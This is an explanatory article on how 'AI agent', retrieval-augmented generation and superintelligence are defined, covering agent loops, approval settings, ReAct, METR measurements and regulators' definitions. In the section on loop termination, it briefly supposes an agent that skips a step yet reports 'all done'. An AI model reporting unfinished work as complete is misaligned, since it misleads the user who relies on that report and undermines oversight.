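# How "AI agent", "retrieval-augmented generation" and "artificial superintelligence" are defined and used in public discussion

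## What the three terms name, and what a definition must settle

Companies, journalists, campaigners and legislators use the terms "AI agent", "retrieval-augmented generation" (RAG) and "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) when they discuss artificial intelligence. Roughly, an AI agent is a system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, RAG is a way of giving a program documents to consult before it answers, and ASI is AI that surpasses humans. These definitions are good enough for casual talk, but they leave borderline cases open, and people settle those cases differently.

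This invented news sentence uses all three terms: "A software firm has sold the tax office an AI agent that uses retrieval-augmented generation to prevent mistakes, and the firm's founder calls it a first step towards artificial superintelligence." To judge it, a reader needs to know whether the program changes tax records by itself or only drafts letters for a clerk to sign. The reader also needs to know which documents the program looks up and whether looking them up prevents mistakes. The founder's remark means little until we know whom a superintelligence has to outperform, at what, and by how much.

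### The words underneath

Current chatbots and agents are built around a language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text to generate text one piece at a time. A chatbot is a product that answers a user's messages in conversation, and OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known example.

A language model can take only a limited amount of text into account at one time, called its context window. The window typically holds the user's question, the conversation so far, standing instructions from the company that runs the product, and any documents the surrounding software has added. If parliament changed a tax allowance last week and the model finished training months ago, the model can rely only on the old rule unless the new one is in the context window.

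A language model by itself cannot open a taxpayer's file, because it only produces text. Developers get around this with tool calls. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and other software carries it out, for example by running a search, doing a calculation, sending an email or changing a file. The result usually goes back into the context window, where the model can use it. Many chatbots also have tools, so tools alone do not distinguish an agent from a chatbot.

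A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact, such as a tax deduction that never existed. A figure that happens to be correct is still unsupported if it doesn't appear in the document the model cites for it. Some people dislike the word. Technology and Society's *On the Speculative Terminology Surrounding AI* (2026), an essay by the adviser Colin Ashruf, objects that hallucinations are symptoms of a malfunctioning human mind, whereas a program that invents a paper by a nonexistent author has run exactly as its designers built it. That is a fair point about the mechanism, which produces both true and false sentences, but the word is now standard.

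In RAG, "retrieval" means fetching documents from outside the model. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the word differently. It classes hallucination as a failure of "retrieval precision", meaning retrieval from what the model has stored, by analogy with human memory.

The last of the background terms is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most kinds of mental work. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the term became popular in the late 1990s and early 2000s among researchers who felt their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess and wanted to return to broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers it as a put-down of everyone with more limited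 aims.

Definitions of AGI still differ. OpenAI's charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hendrycks and colleagues require the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and expressly leave economic value to others. A system could meet one definition but not the other. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that it had arrived. As AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, neither of them named a definition or a test. People commonly place ASI above AGI, so uncertainty about AGI carries over to ASI.

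### A technique, a behaviour and a level of ability

The three terms name different kinds of thing, and a reader has to check them in different ways.

RAG is a technique, so an engineer with access to the tax office's system can check whether the software fetches relevant documents and gives them to the language model before it answers. An outsider may be unable to check, but there is still a fact about whether the system uses RAG. Using RAG doesn't guarantee that the system prevents mistakes, because the software might fetch last year's rules. The invented sentence conflates these two claims.

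"Agent" names a way of behaving, and the behaviour comes in degrees. Systems differ in autonomy, which is how far they act without a person approving or directing each step. Imagine four versions of the tax product. The first answers questions about allowances. The second reads a taxpayer's file and drafts a letter, which a clerk must approve. The third sends routine letters unaided but needs approval to change a record. The fourth takes ten thousand overdue cases on Monday and has dealt with them by Friday. Most people would probably call the first a chatbot and the fourth an agent. Knowing everything about the second and third would not settle what to call them, because someone has to decide how much autonomy makes a system an agent.

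This is an ordinary problem with vague words. Swartz (1997), in *Definitions, Dictionaries, and Meanings*, gives the example of a meteorologist who calls the air "hazy" when nothing is visible a mile away. The one-mile cutoff is a convention, but such choices can have large consequences. Hitchcock's *Definition* uses the example of the World Bank's definition of extreme poverty. The bank's researchers once set the threshold at a daily income of $1.25 in 2005 prices, and later replaced it with $1.90 in 2011 prices. Hitchcock observes that nobody can work out what share of the world's population lives in extreme poverty until somebody picks a figure. Similarly, a headline about how many companies use AI agents depends on a choice about what counts as an AI agent.

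ASI names a level of ability, but "surpasses humans" doesn't fully specify that level. A definition must also settle whom the system surpasses, by how much, and at which tasks. The comparison could be with the average adult, the best specialist, an organisation such as the tax office with all its staff, or humanity as a whole. The system's margin over the best accountants, for example, could be narrow, or as wide as their margin over a child. The range of tasks matters because hardly anyone would call IBM's chess computer Deep Blue a superintelligence just for beating the grandmaster Garry Kasparov in the 1990s.

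Definitions of AGI show how much these choices matter. Hendrycks and colleagues compare an AI with one well-educated person and explicitly exclude the combined knowledge of all such people, which would be a much higher standard. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale that runs from "No AI" through "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" to "Superhuman". At the "Emerging" level, a system has to match or slightly outperform an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks. But as Scientific American notes, the proposal didn't specify which tasks to use, how many of them a system must handle to count as general, or how to measure human performance. Proposed thresholds for ASI vary at least as much.

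### Four kinds of definition

When two people disagree about what an AI agent is, it helps to ask what each is using the definition for. Four overlapping kinds of definition come up repeatedly in arguments about AI.

A reporting definition describes how people already use a word. Hitchcock treats it as a hypothesis that can be tested against actual usage and found wrong. For example, one online dictionary defines a clock as an instrument not designed to be worn or carried about. That definition fails because people talk about travel alarm clocks. An apparent counterexample may also involve a different sense of the word. An estate agent is not a piece of software, but this is no objection to defining "agent" as software in the AI sense, because "estate agent" uses another sense of the word.

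A stipulating definition sets what a word means in a particular setting. A researcher might write: "In this paper, an 'agent' is any program that makes more than ten tool calls without human approval." This commits the writer to a usage and asks the reader to accept it, so it is neither true nor false, though it can be unwise. The researcher can settle what the word means in the paper but can only recommend that usage to everyone else. Even within the paper, the meaning may slip. Swartz has noticed that writers who announce a restricted sense for a familiar word often return to the ordinary one within a few pages without realizing it.

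An operational definition specifies a test and what result counts. Body temperature, for example, is the final reading of an electronic thermometer held under the tongue. On one such definition, a person is severely depressed if they score from 29 to 63 on the Beck Depression Inventory, a standard questionnaire. Hendrycks and colleagues attempt something similar for AGI. They take ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory, vision and speed, from a psychological theory of human cognition, and test AI systems on tasks adapted from psychologists' tests for people. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and a total of 100% means AGI. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025), scored 27% and 57% respectively. The method is attractive because people who disagree about what intelligence is can still agree on what the test showed.

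An operational definition can also equate a quality with the test used to measure it. Swartz describes psychologists who said that by "intelligence" they meant only a score on their own test. If another lab defines the word by a different test, nobody can say which test is better, because by the labs' own definitions the two measure different things. For this reason, Hitchcock regards an operational definition as one way of finding out whether a word applies, not necessarily the only one.

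The test conditions also matter. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra took ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. It scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("When does AGI count as having really arrived?"), interprets the lower score as closer to the ability of the model alone and the higher one as the ability of a whole system tuned for the purpose. Both results are genuine, so a definition that said only "scores above 90% on ARC-AGI-3" would include or exclude Astra depending on the setup, which it doesn't specify. ARC Prize, which organises the test, did not claim that the model was AGI.

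A legal definition is a stipulation backed by the force of a law or contract. One agreement that Hitchcock quotes defines "business day" to exclude weekends and any day on which banks in New York or New Jersey close. Everyone knows roughly what a business day is, but the parties need the clause if they disagree about a deadline. Lawmakers sometimes define a term by a test. In the early 1970s Iowa planned to act against people who released "objectionable odors", and a state commission had to define the term. According to the magazine report that Swartz reproduces, the commissioners settled on a smell that lasts more than three hours, occurs more than once in three months, and offends 30% of at least 30 randomly selected local residents. After debating for most of an hour, they also decided that an odour can be objectionable even when nobody is there to smell it.

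Any of these can also serve as advocacy. The World Bank's poverty line serves its own statistics, but governments also use it to guide policy. Swartz gives a harsher example, a definition of "government" as "the subjugation of the masses by bureaucrats", which includes the whole argument in the definition. Defining superintelligence as a danger, or as a cure for disease, does much the same thing.

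### Conditions, and how definitions fail

The standard way to analyze a definition is to list its conditions. A condition is necessary if the word can't apply to anything that fails to meet it, and sufficient if meeting it is enough for the word to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* uses an elephant as an example. If every elephant has a trunk, then having a trunk is necessary for being an elephant, and being an elephant is sufficient for having a trunk. A full definition needs a set of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. For example, a triangle is flat, closed, straight-sided and three-sided, and without any one of these four conditions the definition would include other shapes.

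One workable definition of an AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses its next steps and carries them out with tools until a task is done. A program that always runs the same search steps in the same order does not qualify, because the programmer chose the steps. A chatbot that writes a holiday plan but books nothing does not qualify either, because it used no tools. Each added condition normally reduces the number of systems that qualify. For example, many products would no longer qualify if the definition also required a system to work for an hour without human approval.

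A definition can be too broad or too narrow. Hitchcock uses "house" as an example. "A building designed for people to live in" includes blocks of flats, which English speakers do not call houses, while "a building designed for a single family" excludes the duplex. For "AI agent", "software that does things for a user" would be too broad because it includes a spreadsheet. "Software that works for days without asking anyone" would be too narrow because it excludes a coding assistant that edits and tests a program by itself but asks permission before deleting files. A definition can also be too broad and too narrow at once. "A program that chats in plain English and does office work" includes a chatbot that drafts memos but excludes an agent that repairs software overnight without chatting.

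These objections are strongest where people already agree on most of the cases. They have less force against a stipulation, which isn't meant to follow usage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) explains that standards vary with purpose. A boundary commission wants precision, a lexicographer wants accuracy, and a supreme court wants fairness. The entry also describes a middle course between following usage and stipulating, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication. It keeps the central uses of a word and settles the doubtful ones by decision. Many technical definitions of "agent" are best read as explications and judged by whether those decisions suit the job. A safety regulator might reasonably include the tax program that asks before changing a record, while a firm counting staff hours saved might leave it out.

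There may also be no single set of conditions that fits every use of a term. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what all games have in common and found only overlapping similarities. Chess has winners, for example, but a child throwing a ball at a wall is playing a game without any. Dictionary writers can handle such words by adding "usually" or "typically", but lawmakers have a harder time. If a statute applies to AI agents that "typically" act without approval, a court still has to decide whether it applies to the particular agent in a case.

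## How an AI agent works, and what "agent" meant earlier

An AI agent, as the term is used here, relies on ordinary software that runs a language model repeatedly, each time giving it the results of its latest tool calls. Engineers call this cycle the agent loop.

### The loop, step by step

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the loop for developers in five steps. First, the software puts the user's request into the context window, along with standing instructions and a description of each available tool. Second, the model produces text, one or more tool calls, or both. Third, the software carries out the calls and adds the results to the context window. Fourth, the second and third steps repeat as long as the model keeps calling tools. Fifth, when the model responds without a tool call, the loop ends and the user receives that response. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin,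 2026) describes essentially the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which also has a tool for writing and updating a plan.

Suppose the treasurer of a gardening club asks an AI agent to find an evening next week when all five committee members are free, book a room at the village hall, and email everyone the details. The agent has tools that read the members' calendars, look up and book rooms on the hall's website, and send email. The treasurer has set it to require her approval for bookings but not for emails.

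1. The model requests the five calendars and the hall's timetable. Everyone is free on Thursday. So are the main hall, at £40, and a small room, at £15.
2. The model requests a booking for the main hall. The software pauses and shows the treasurer the request. She refuses it and types that the small room is big enough. Her refusal and her comment go into the context window.
3. The model requests the small room. The treasurer approves, the software makes the booking, and the website returns a confirmation number.
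4. The model requests an email to all five members with the day, time and room. The software sends it immediately.
5. The model writes a short message telling the treasurer that the meeting is arranged. The message contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

When the treasurer refused the main hall, her refusal appeared in the model's context window, and the model then chose the small room. No programmer had written a rule for that case. If a programmer had fixed the sequence of steps in advance, Anthropic would call the system a workflow instead of an agent.

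The model also determined when the loop stopped. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, this kind of loop ends when the model judges that it has finished or needs more information. That judgment can be wrong. If the model had skipped the email and written "all done" after the third turn, the loop would still have ended.

Developers can also limit the number of turns in a run or the money spent on it. These limits are crude, since a limit of three turns in the example would have stopped the agent after it booked the club's room but before it sent any invitations. Anthropic uses "turn" for one pass through the loop, while Bolin uses it for everything between a user's message and the final reply, which might include hundreds of tool calls.

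### Where a person can step in

The treasurer approved one action, refused another and never saw the email before it went out. She could also have interrupted the run at any time. According to *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, pressing Escape cancels the tool call in progress. A user can also type a correction without stopping the run, and the model receives it once the current calls finish.

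The same model in the same loop can have very different degrees of autonomy, depending on a setting that controls how often the software asks for approval. In Claude Code's "Manual" mode, it asks before editing files or running commands. In "Accept edits" mode, it edits files freely but still asks about most other commands. In "Plan" mode, the model explores the files and proposes changes without making them. In "Auto" mode, a program called a classifier reviews most actions and blocks those it labels risky, without asking the user. Recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in Auto mode.

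Approval matters most for actions that nobody can undo. Claude Code copies each file before changing it, so a user can restore the old version. It can't do this for actions on remote systems such as databases, and the treasurer can't recall her email either.

It also matters whether a restriction is an instruction to the model or a setting in the software. The treasurer could have written "show me the email before you send it" in her request, and this would probably have worked in a run of five turns. But the context window fills up during long runs. Claude Code then replaces older material with a summary, and Anthropic warns that instructions from early in the conversation may get lost. A setting that blocks email until she approves it would still apply, because the surrounding software enforces it. For standing instructions, Anthropic recommends a separate file, which the software adds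 to every request.

The window fills up because the model needs the record of what has happened so far. Codex sends the whole conversation with each request. If every step adds the same amount of text, the tenth request is ten times as long as the first, and a run of 100 steps sends 5,050 times as much text in total as a single step. Bolin explains that Codex avoids most of the extra computation by reusing earlier work on the unchanged beginning of the record, but this doesn't make the window larger.

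### ReAct and what has changed since 2022

The loop resembles ReAct (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a method whose name is short for "reasoning" and "acting". ReAct combines chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a language model to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers, with using a language model to choose actions, such as clicking a link on a web page. Researchers had mostly studied the two separately.

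Suppose a system can take any action in a set *A*, such as searching or clicking. ReAct enlarges this set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* contains every possible piece of text. The paper calls any text the model picks from *L* a "thought". A thought joins the record of earlier actions and observations, where it can influence the next choice, but it changes nothing in the outside world. The model might use a thought to split a question into parts, or to note that a search failed and suggest other words.

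Yao and colleagues ran most of their tests on PaLM-540B, a Google language model, without training it further. They showed it a few examples of people solving similar tasks, with the people's thoughts written in. For questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles, the model could search for an article, look up a phrase in it, or finish with an answer. ReAct answered 27.4% of these questions correctly, slightly less than the 29.4% for chain-of-thought prompting alone. On a second test, where the model had to judge whether Wikipedia supported a claim, ReAct scored 60.9% and chain-of-thought prompting scored 56.3%.

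The researchers also read 200 of the model's attempts at the Wikipedia questions and found reasons for the mixed result. Access to Wikipedia reduced hallucination, which accounted for 56% of the failures they examined under chain-of-thought prompting and none under ReAct. But ReAct's format made faulty reasoning more common. It caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% under chain-of-thought prompting. Sometimes the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions.

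ReAct had a clearer advantage in tasks that needed many actions. In ALFWorld, a text game about finding and moving household objects, it succeeded in 71% of games with its best set of examples, compared with 45% for the best result without the thoughts. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, ReAct chose a fully suitable product 40% of the time, while human experts did so 59.6% of the time.

*ReAct* attributes these gains to mixing thoughts with actions, but *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports that success in tasks such as ALFWorld came from how closely the worked examples matched the test problems. It also reports that small changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, could make the method perform worse. The original experiment could not rule out this explanation, because its prompts with and without thoughts both used examples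 of the same type of task as the test.

Current agents still mix reasoning with tool calls, but they depend much less on a handful of worked examples. Codex gives the model a description of each tool and the format for requesting it. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. Agents can also take a wider range of actions now. ReAct could read a few sentences of Wikipedia at a time, and it stopped at five or seven steps on the Wikipedia tasks because more steps didn't help. Codex can run commands on the user's computer, and searching for documents is just one of the actions an agent may take.

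### How much work agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's "time horizon" as the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed with a given reliability, such as half the time. An agent with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task much sooner than a human expert would.

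At the start of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured time horizon on software tasks, about five hours at 50% reliability (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Claude Opus 4.6 soon raised the record to about 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, cautions against taking the 12-hour figure literally, because the test had few very long tasks and the plausible range was 5.3 to 66 hours.

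By November 2026, models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The length of the tasks that models could finish was doubling about every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year. METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks by then, so the figures from January and November aren't strictly comparable. The November figures come from METR's report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

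Agents are weaker at work that a computer can't easily check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. This is probably partly because reinforcement learning works well when software can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm.

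Office work includes both kinds of task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists filling in online forms, updating customer records and organising a calendar among the jobs the model can do. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task. An agent can check that the treasurer's email went to five addresses, but it takes judgment to tell whether the wording will annoy the member who wanted the main hall.

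### The textbook agent and the thermostat

Computer scientists used the word "agent" long before language models could call tools. The best-known definition comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Its chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as anything that "can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through actuators, the parts that produce an effect. A person senses with eyes and acts with hands, while a robot uses cameras and motors. A software agent might receive keystrokes and write files.

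A thermostat is also an agent under this definition. Its environment is the room, its sensor is a thermometer, and its actuator is the switch that turns the heating on and off. *Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides by Russell, Norvig and Roli based on the textbook, lists thermostats as agents alongside humans and robots. The definition doesn't require a language model, a complicated task or any ability to learn.

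The definition is deliberately broad. The textbook describes the idea of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems", not a way to divide the world into agents and everything else. Even a pocket calculator counts as an agent that displays "4" after someone presses "2 + 2 =", although describing it this way explains very little about calculators. The definition lets researchers describe very different systems in the same terms, by what each one perceives and how it responds. But nearly any product would meet it, so it doesn't help a buyer judge whether a product deserves to be sold as an "AI agent".

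Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, wanted a definition that would exclude some software. They pointed out that every program is an agent under the textbook's definition if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting. Under their own definition, an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time. It also pursues its own agenda, which a designer may have given it, and its actions affect what it senses later.

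Their main example of a program that isn't an agent is one that calculates a company's payroll. It takes in data and produces payments, but the payments don't normally affect the data it takes in later. It also runs once and then stops until somebody starts it again. For the same reasons, an ordinary spell-checker isn't an agent, but one that corrects mistakes as a person types might be.

A thermostat still counts as an agent under Franklin and Graesser's definition, because it runs continuously, its designer gave it a goal, and the heat it switches on changes the temperature it measures next. Franklin and Graesser accepted this result and conceded that their class of agents was "too large to be useful as is". They suggested adding properties, such as learning or communicating with others, to suit particular purposes.

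The gardening club's agent meets their conditions while it runs, since booking the small room changes the timetable it would retrieve if it visited the hall's website again. A chatbot without tools is harder to classify because its answers affect what the user types next, but between messages it waits for someone to start it, like the payroll program.

### Weak and strong agents

In *Intelligent Agents*, a 1995 survey of the research, Wooldridge and Jennings distinguished a weak and a strong notion of agency. Under the weak notion, an agent operates without direct human intervention, communicates with other agents, responds to changes in its environment, and takes the initiative in pursuing goals. A simple household thermostat would probably not qualify, because it doesn't communicate with other agents and only reacts to the temperature.

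Under the strong notion, people also design or describe the system using ideas they normally apply to humans, such as belief, knowledge and intention. People can easily describe almost anything this way. Wooldridge and Jennings take an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who described a light switch as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. This description fits everything the switch does, but it is useless because we already have a simpler explanation. Wooldridge and Jennings therefore reserve the word "agent" for systems whose simplest consistent description needs such mental terms. By this standard, whether something is an agent depends partly on how well we can explain it without them.

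These older texts also define autonomy differently. Wooldridge and Jennings mean roughly that a system operates without people directing it, which is close to the usual meaning today. Russell and Norvig mean that a system relies on what it has learned from experience instead of what its designer built in. A thermostat that works all winter without supervision is autonomous in the first sense but not the second, because it follows a fixed rule. A program that learned from every case but needed a clerk's approval for each action would be autonomous only in the second sense.

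"Agent" was already a fashionable word when Wooldridge and Jennings wrote. A consulting firm had forecast that the agent industry would be worth $3.5 billion by 2000. Wooldridge and Jennings worried that "agent" might become a "noise" term, used so loosely that it would confuse researchers. They also imagined a future digital assistant that, on learning its owner's conference paper had been accepted, would look up the cheapest and most convenient travel without being told to, much as current agents can.

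### Several agents before language models

By then, researchers were also building systems of several agents, in a field called distributed artificial intelligence. Air traffic control was one of the field's long-standing subjects. Wooldridge and Jennings imagine a country whose control system fails in bad weather, and the computers of neighbouring countries negotiate to track the affected flights. These systems needed a common language for messages between agents. Researchers also had to decide whether to assume "benevolence", meaning that the agents' goals never conflict.

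Other multi-agent systems were much simpler. Franklin and Graesser describe Sumpy, a program that maintained files on a computer. One part moved through the file system, another compressed files, a third made backups, and a fourth put the program to sleep when the computer was busy. Franklin and Graesser counted Sumpy as both one agent and four because each part could sense and act by itself, even though the parts hardly communicated.

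Claude Code can also divide a job among several agents. The main agent gives part of the work to a subagent, which has its own context window and returns only its final response. Unlike Sumpy's parts, which had fixed jobs, a subagent can receive a task that the main agent's model has just written in plain English.

### Acting for someone else

Franklin and Graesser noticed two ordinary meanings behind the definitions they collected. An agent can be someone who acts, or someone who acts in place of another person with permission. They built their definition on the first meaning, since anyone who acts for another must also act. IBM had used the second meaning in a paper on its agent strategy, which described software that works "on behalf of a user or another program" with some independence and some knowledge of the user's goals.

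The second meaning is also the legal one. In law, an agent acts for a principal, the person who grants the authority. If you send a friend to an auction with permission to spend up to £500, and the friend buys a table for £450, you generally owe the auction house the money. If the friend bids £5,000, there may be a dispute about who has to pay, and the outcome will depend on what you authorised and what the auctioneer could reasonably believe.

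The thermostat acts in the first sense, but hardly anyone would say it represents the homeowner. The gardening club's agent comes much closer to representing the treasurer. It books a room in the club's name and writes to people who may assume she approved every word. Her settings give it something like limited authority. It may read calendars and send email, but it needs her consent to spend money. Anthropic encourages users to think this way when it advises them to treat Claude Code like "a capable colleague" and delegate to it.

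A software agent differs from the friend at the auction in legal responsibility. The friend has legal duties to you, and you can sue if the friend ignores your limit. Software has no such duties and can't pay compensation. If the tax office's agent sends a thousand people the wrong bill, calling it an "agent" doesn't settle whether the office, the firm that sold the software or the developer of the model should be held responsible. That depends on what the office allowed the system to do, who could have stopped it, and what the seller promised.

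## Where current definitions of "AI agent" and "agentic AI" disagree

In February 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on policy, published a paper by Luis Aranda and Kasumi Sugimoto comparing existing definitions of "AI agent" and "agentic AI". *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* lists the features mentioned in each definition and matches them to the parts of the OECD's own definition of an AI system.

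The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, to meet an explicit or implicit objective. The outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they can influence physical or virtual environments. The EU's AI Act has a very similar definition.

According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, all 18 sources in the comparison mention objectives and outputs (usually actions, for agents), but only four mention data or input. Most also mention autonomy, and many mention influencing the environment and adapting to change. Inference also comes up often, but is usually only implied.

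These counts show which ideas recur, but not how far people agree. A writer may leave data out of a definition because every program obviously uses some, and two writers who both mention autonomy may mean very different degrees of it.

### The OECD's distinctions

Aranda and Sugimoto conclude that "AI agent" and "agentic AI" are not interchangeable. According to the OECD's summary, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, an AI agent perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy, uses tools as needed to achieve specific goals, and adapts to changing circumstances. "Agentic AI" generally refers to several coordinated agents that divide tasks and pursue complex objectives over long periods with little human supervision. By these definitions, the gardening club's agent is an AI agent but isn't agentic AI.

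The working paper also separates autonomy from agency. PPC Land reports that autonomy means acting without direct human involvement, while agency means forming goals independently, reasoning about the long term and adapting a strategy. A thermostat or a basic self-driving car can have autonomy without agency.

If agency requires independent goals, the vocabulary becomes awkward, because most products sold as agents get their goals from a user and so can be "agentic" with hardly any agency. The gardening club's agent chose which room to try next, but it didn't decide that the committee should meet. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) uses "agency" less strictly, for systems that receive an end goal and some constraints from a person and find the means themselves. One of its examples is a driverless taxi, whose passenger couldn't specify every action on the journey.

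The OECD paper then describes four levels of "action autonomy":

- **No-action:** the system recommends something, and a person decides whether to do it.
- **Low-action:** the system proposes an action and carries it out only if a person approves.
- **Medium-action:** the system acts unless a person stops it.
- **High-action:** the system acts without any human involvement.

The treasurer's agent had low-action autonomy for bookings, which needed her approval, and medium-action autonomy for emails, which didn't. So each level applies to a particular kind of action under particular settings, and one product may operate at several levels.

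### What regulators and public bodies mean

EU law has no definition of an AI agent. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes broad agreement that an agent must be able to process input from its environment and take actions that may interact with or affect it. A tool call is enough to count as such an action. The Commission says an agent will "typically" contain a general-purpose AI model, but that it can't be more precise because people use the term for different things.

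The Commission holds that agents don't need their own category because the AI Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models already cover them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) likewise argues that legislators deliberately defined AI systems by what they do, so that the law wouldn't need a new definition whenever the technology changed.

After the Commission shared its initial views in late 2025, the EU lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky asked it to clarify whether agents always count as AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). He warned that the Act's definition might not capture agents' autonomous actions. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares eleven laws and policy frameworks from four continents, argues more broadly that such frameworks overlook the design decisions that determine whether an agentic system causes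 harm.

The ICO, Britain's data protection authority, describes an agent as software that carries out tasks with "varying levels of sophistication and automation", and gives automatic stock ordering as an example. It uses "agentic AI" more narrowly, to mean a language model or similar general-purpose model that developers have connected to tools such as databases, memory or a computer's operating system.

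Darous (2026), in *Agentic AI*, compares several European definitions. Romain Darous is an engineer at the CNIL, the French data protection authority. The definitions he collects include these:

- The AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, defines an AI agent as an AI system that uses language models to achieve objectives. An agentic AI system contains one or more agents.
- The EDPS, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, describes an AI agent as a single system that performs certain tasks autonomously. Agentic AI coordinates several agents.
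- The CIANum, a French advisory council on AI and digital technology, has one definition for both terms. It covers programs that use AI models to make decisions or carry out actions, including in coordination with each other. The council prefers the term "agentic AI".

Darous quotes the ICO's definition with "autonomy" where the ICO's own page has "automation", perhaps because of a translation through French. The change can matter because many people would hesitate to call an automated process such as automatic stock ordering autonomous.

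### What companies mean

Companies that sell tools for building agents tend to define agents by how they work internally. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses "agentic systems" as the general term for both fixed workflows and agents, in which the model directs the process. Anthropic explains that its customers already used "agent" for both, and for fully autonomous systems that run for long periods.

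OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". It also requires that a language model manage the steps, recognise when the work is finished, and choose among tools both for gathering information and for taking action. The guide excludes simple chatbots and programs that only classify the mood of a text.

But the guide's own examples don't always meet these conditions. One is a "Weather agent" whose only tool looks up the weather, so it can gather information but can't act on it. In another, a manager agent sends a phrase to a "Spanish agent", a "French agent" and an "Italian agent", which only translate it. In programming tools, "agent" often just means a model with a set of instructions. An engineer who builds three of these may truthfully say they have built three agents, even though none would meet the definition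 at the start of the guide.

Google Cloud's *What is an AI agent?* defines agents as software that uses AI "to pursue goals and complete tasks on behalf of users", with reasoning, planning, memory and some autonomy. It describes AI assistants as a kind of agent, but also contrasts the two in a table, where an agent makes decisions independently and an assistant leaves them to the user. It lists question answering and "chit chat" among the things conversational agents do. A chatbot that OpenAI would exclude could therefore count as an agent under Google's description.

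In *Building effective agents*, his commentary on Anthropic's article, the programmer Simon Willison complained that most people who talk about agents seem to assume that everyone shares their definition. He praised Anthropic for stating its definition and keeping to it.

### Whether an agent needs a language model

Anthropic, OpenAI and the AEPD include a language model in their definitions. The OECD doesn't, and the Commission uses the word "typically", which allows exceptions. The difference is smaller in practice because, as Darous points out, bodies that don't mention language models still tend to choose examples that use them.

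Definitions differ on whether systems such as robot vacuum cleaners, computer-controlled video game characters and driverless taxis count as agents. Some rules could reasonably leave these systems out. The ICO notes that systems built on language models can inherit those models' hallucinations and biases, and that they take instructions in ordinary language. A regulator worried about these problems has little reason to include a vacuum cleaner that follows a map in its rules.

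For other purposes, requiring a language model seems arbitrary. If an automated trading program loses a pension fund's money, the harm to pensioners is the same whether or not the program used one. A law that names one kind of model could also become outdated when developers switch to another. A definition based on what the system can do avoids this problem, though it will include many older and simpler programs.

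### Whether searching counts as acting

A research tool might answer questions such as "Which European cities have banned cars from their centres, and what happened to shops there?" Its language model chooses what to search for, reads the results, searches again to fill the gaps, and writes a report. The tool can't send emails, edit files or buy anything.

Under Anthropic's definition this is an agent, because the model directs its own use of tools. It also fits the Commission's description, since the tool interacts with outside websites. The ICO lists research reports among the current uses of agentic AI. OpenAI's and Inria's criteria count against calling it an agent. OpenAI requires an agent to have tools for taking action, and Inria, the French computing research institute, quoted by Darous, distinguishes agentic AI by its autonomy in action, as opposed to mere access to information.

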